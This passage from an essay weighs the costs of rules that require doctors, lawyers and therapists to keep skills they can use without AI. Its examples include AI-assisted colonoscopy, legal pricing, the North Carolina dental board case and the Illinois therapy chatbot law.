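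Practice on recordings avoids most of the harm. Software could also wait a few seconds before marking a growth to give the endoscopist a chance to see it first, though the growth might leave the screen before the mark appeared. A sensible rule would probably combine practice on recordings with a few unaided examinations, and give trainees more of these examinations under supervision.

### Prices, incumbents and substitutes

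Unaided colonoscopies would not cost much more, because the VA found no significant change in procedure time when endoscopists had the software. The added cost could be much higher in law. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs two hours for a contract with AI and ten without it. If one contract in five had to be done without AI, the average price would rise from $600 to $1,080. If the lawyer instead spent 40 hours a year on unaided exercises and 1,500 on clients, the exercises would take up less than 3% of working time.

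Economists also object that licensed professions use their rules to keep out competitors. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law, because the state had not actively supervised it. A board of endoscopists or lawyers could likewise ban cheap AI services on the pretext of protecting unaided skill.

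A regulator can reduce this danger by testing the skill itself, without asking how someone acquired it. Specially trained nurses already perform colonoscopies in Britain, and those who pass the same unaided test as doctors should be allowed to continue. Publishing the results would let outsiders see whether the test predicts good care. The regulator should drop the requirement if the test doesn't predict good care, or if people no longer need the skill.

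Rules of this kind also bind only those who need the licence. A patient has to visit a clinic for a colonoscopy, so local regulators can inspect the equipment and staff, but someone who wants to talk about depression can open a general-purpose chatbot at home. The Illinois law applies to those who offer therapy, and does not punish people for confiding in a chatbot whose maker doesn't present it as a therapist. If licensed therapy remains expensive, the law may preserve therapists' skills while fewer people see therapists.

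Licensing only partly protects lawyers from competition. Only a licensed lawyer can normally represent someone else in court, but people may represent themselves and have AI write their documents. A company can also send contract work to a country with looser rules. A skill requirement that raised prices would encourage both. Courts and insurers could counter this by requiring a licensed lawyer's signature on important documents, but a signature shows only that a lawyer accepted responsibility for the document.

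Many of the workers under the strongest pressure to use AI are unlicensed. About a fifth of American workers hold a licence, and programmers, illustrators and copywriters generally don't need one. A government that wanted to protect their unaided skills through licensing would first have to forbid unlicensed people to sell software, pictures or advertising copy.
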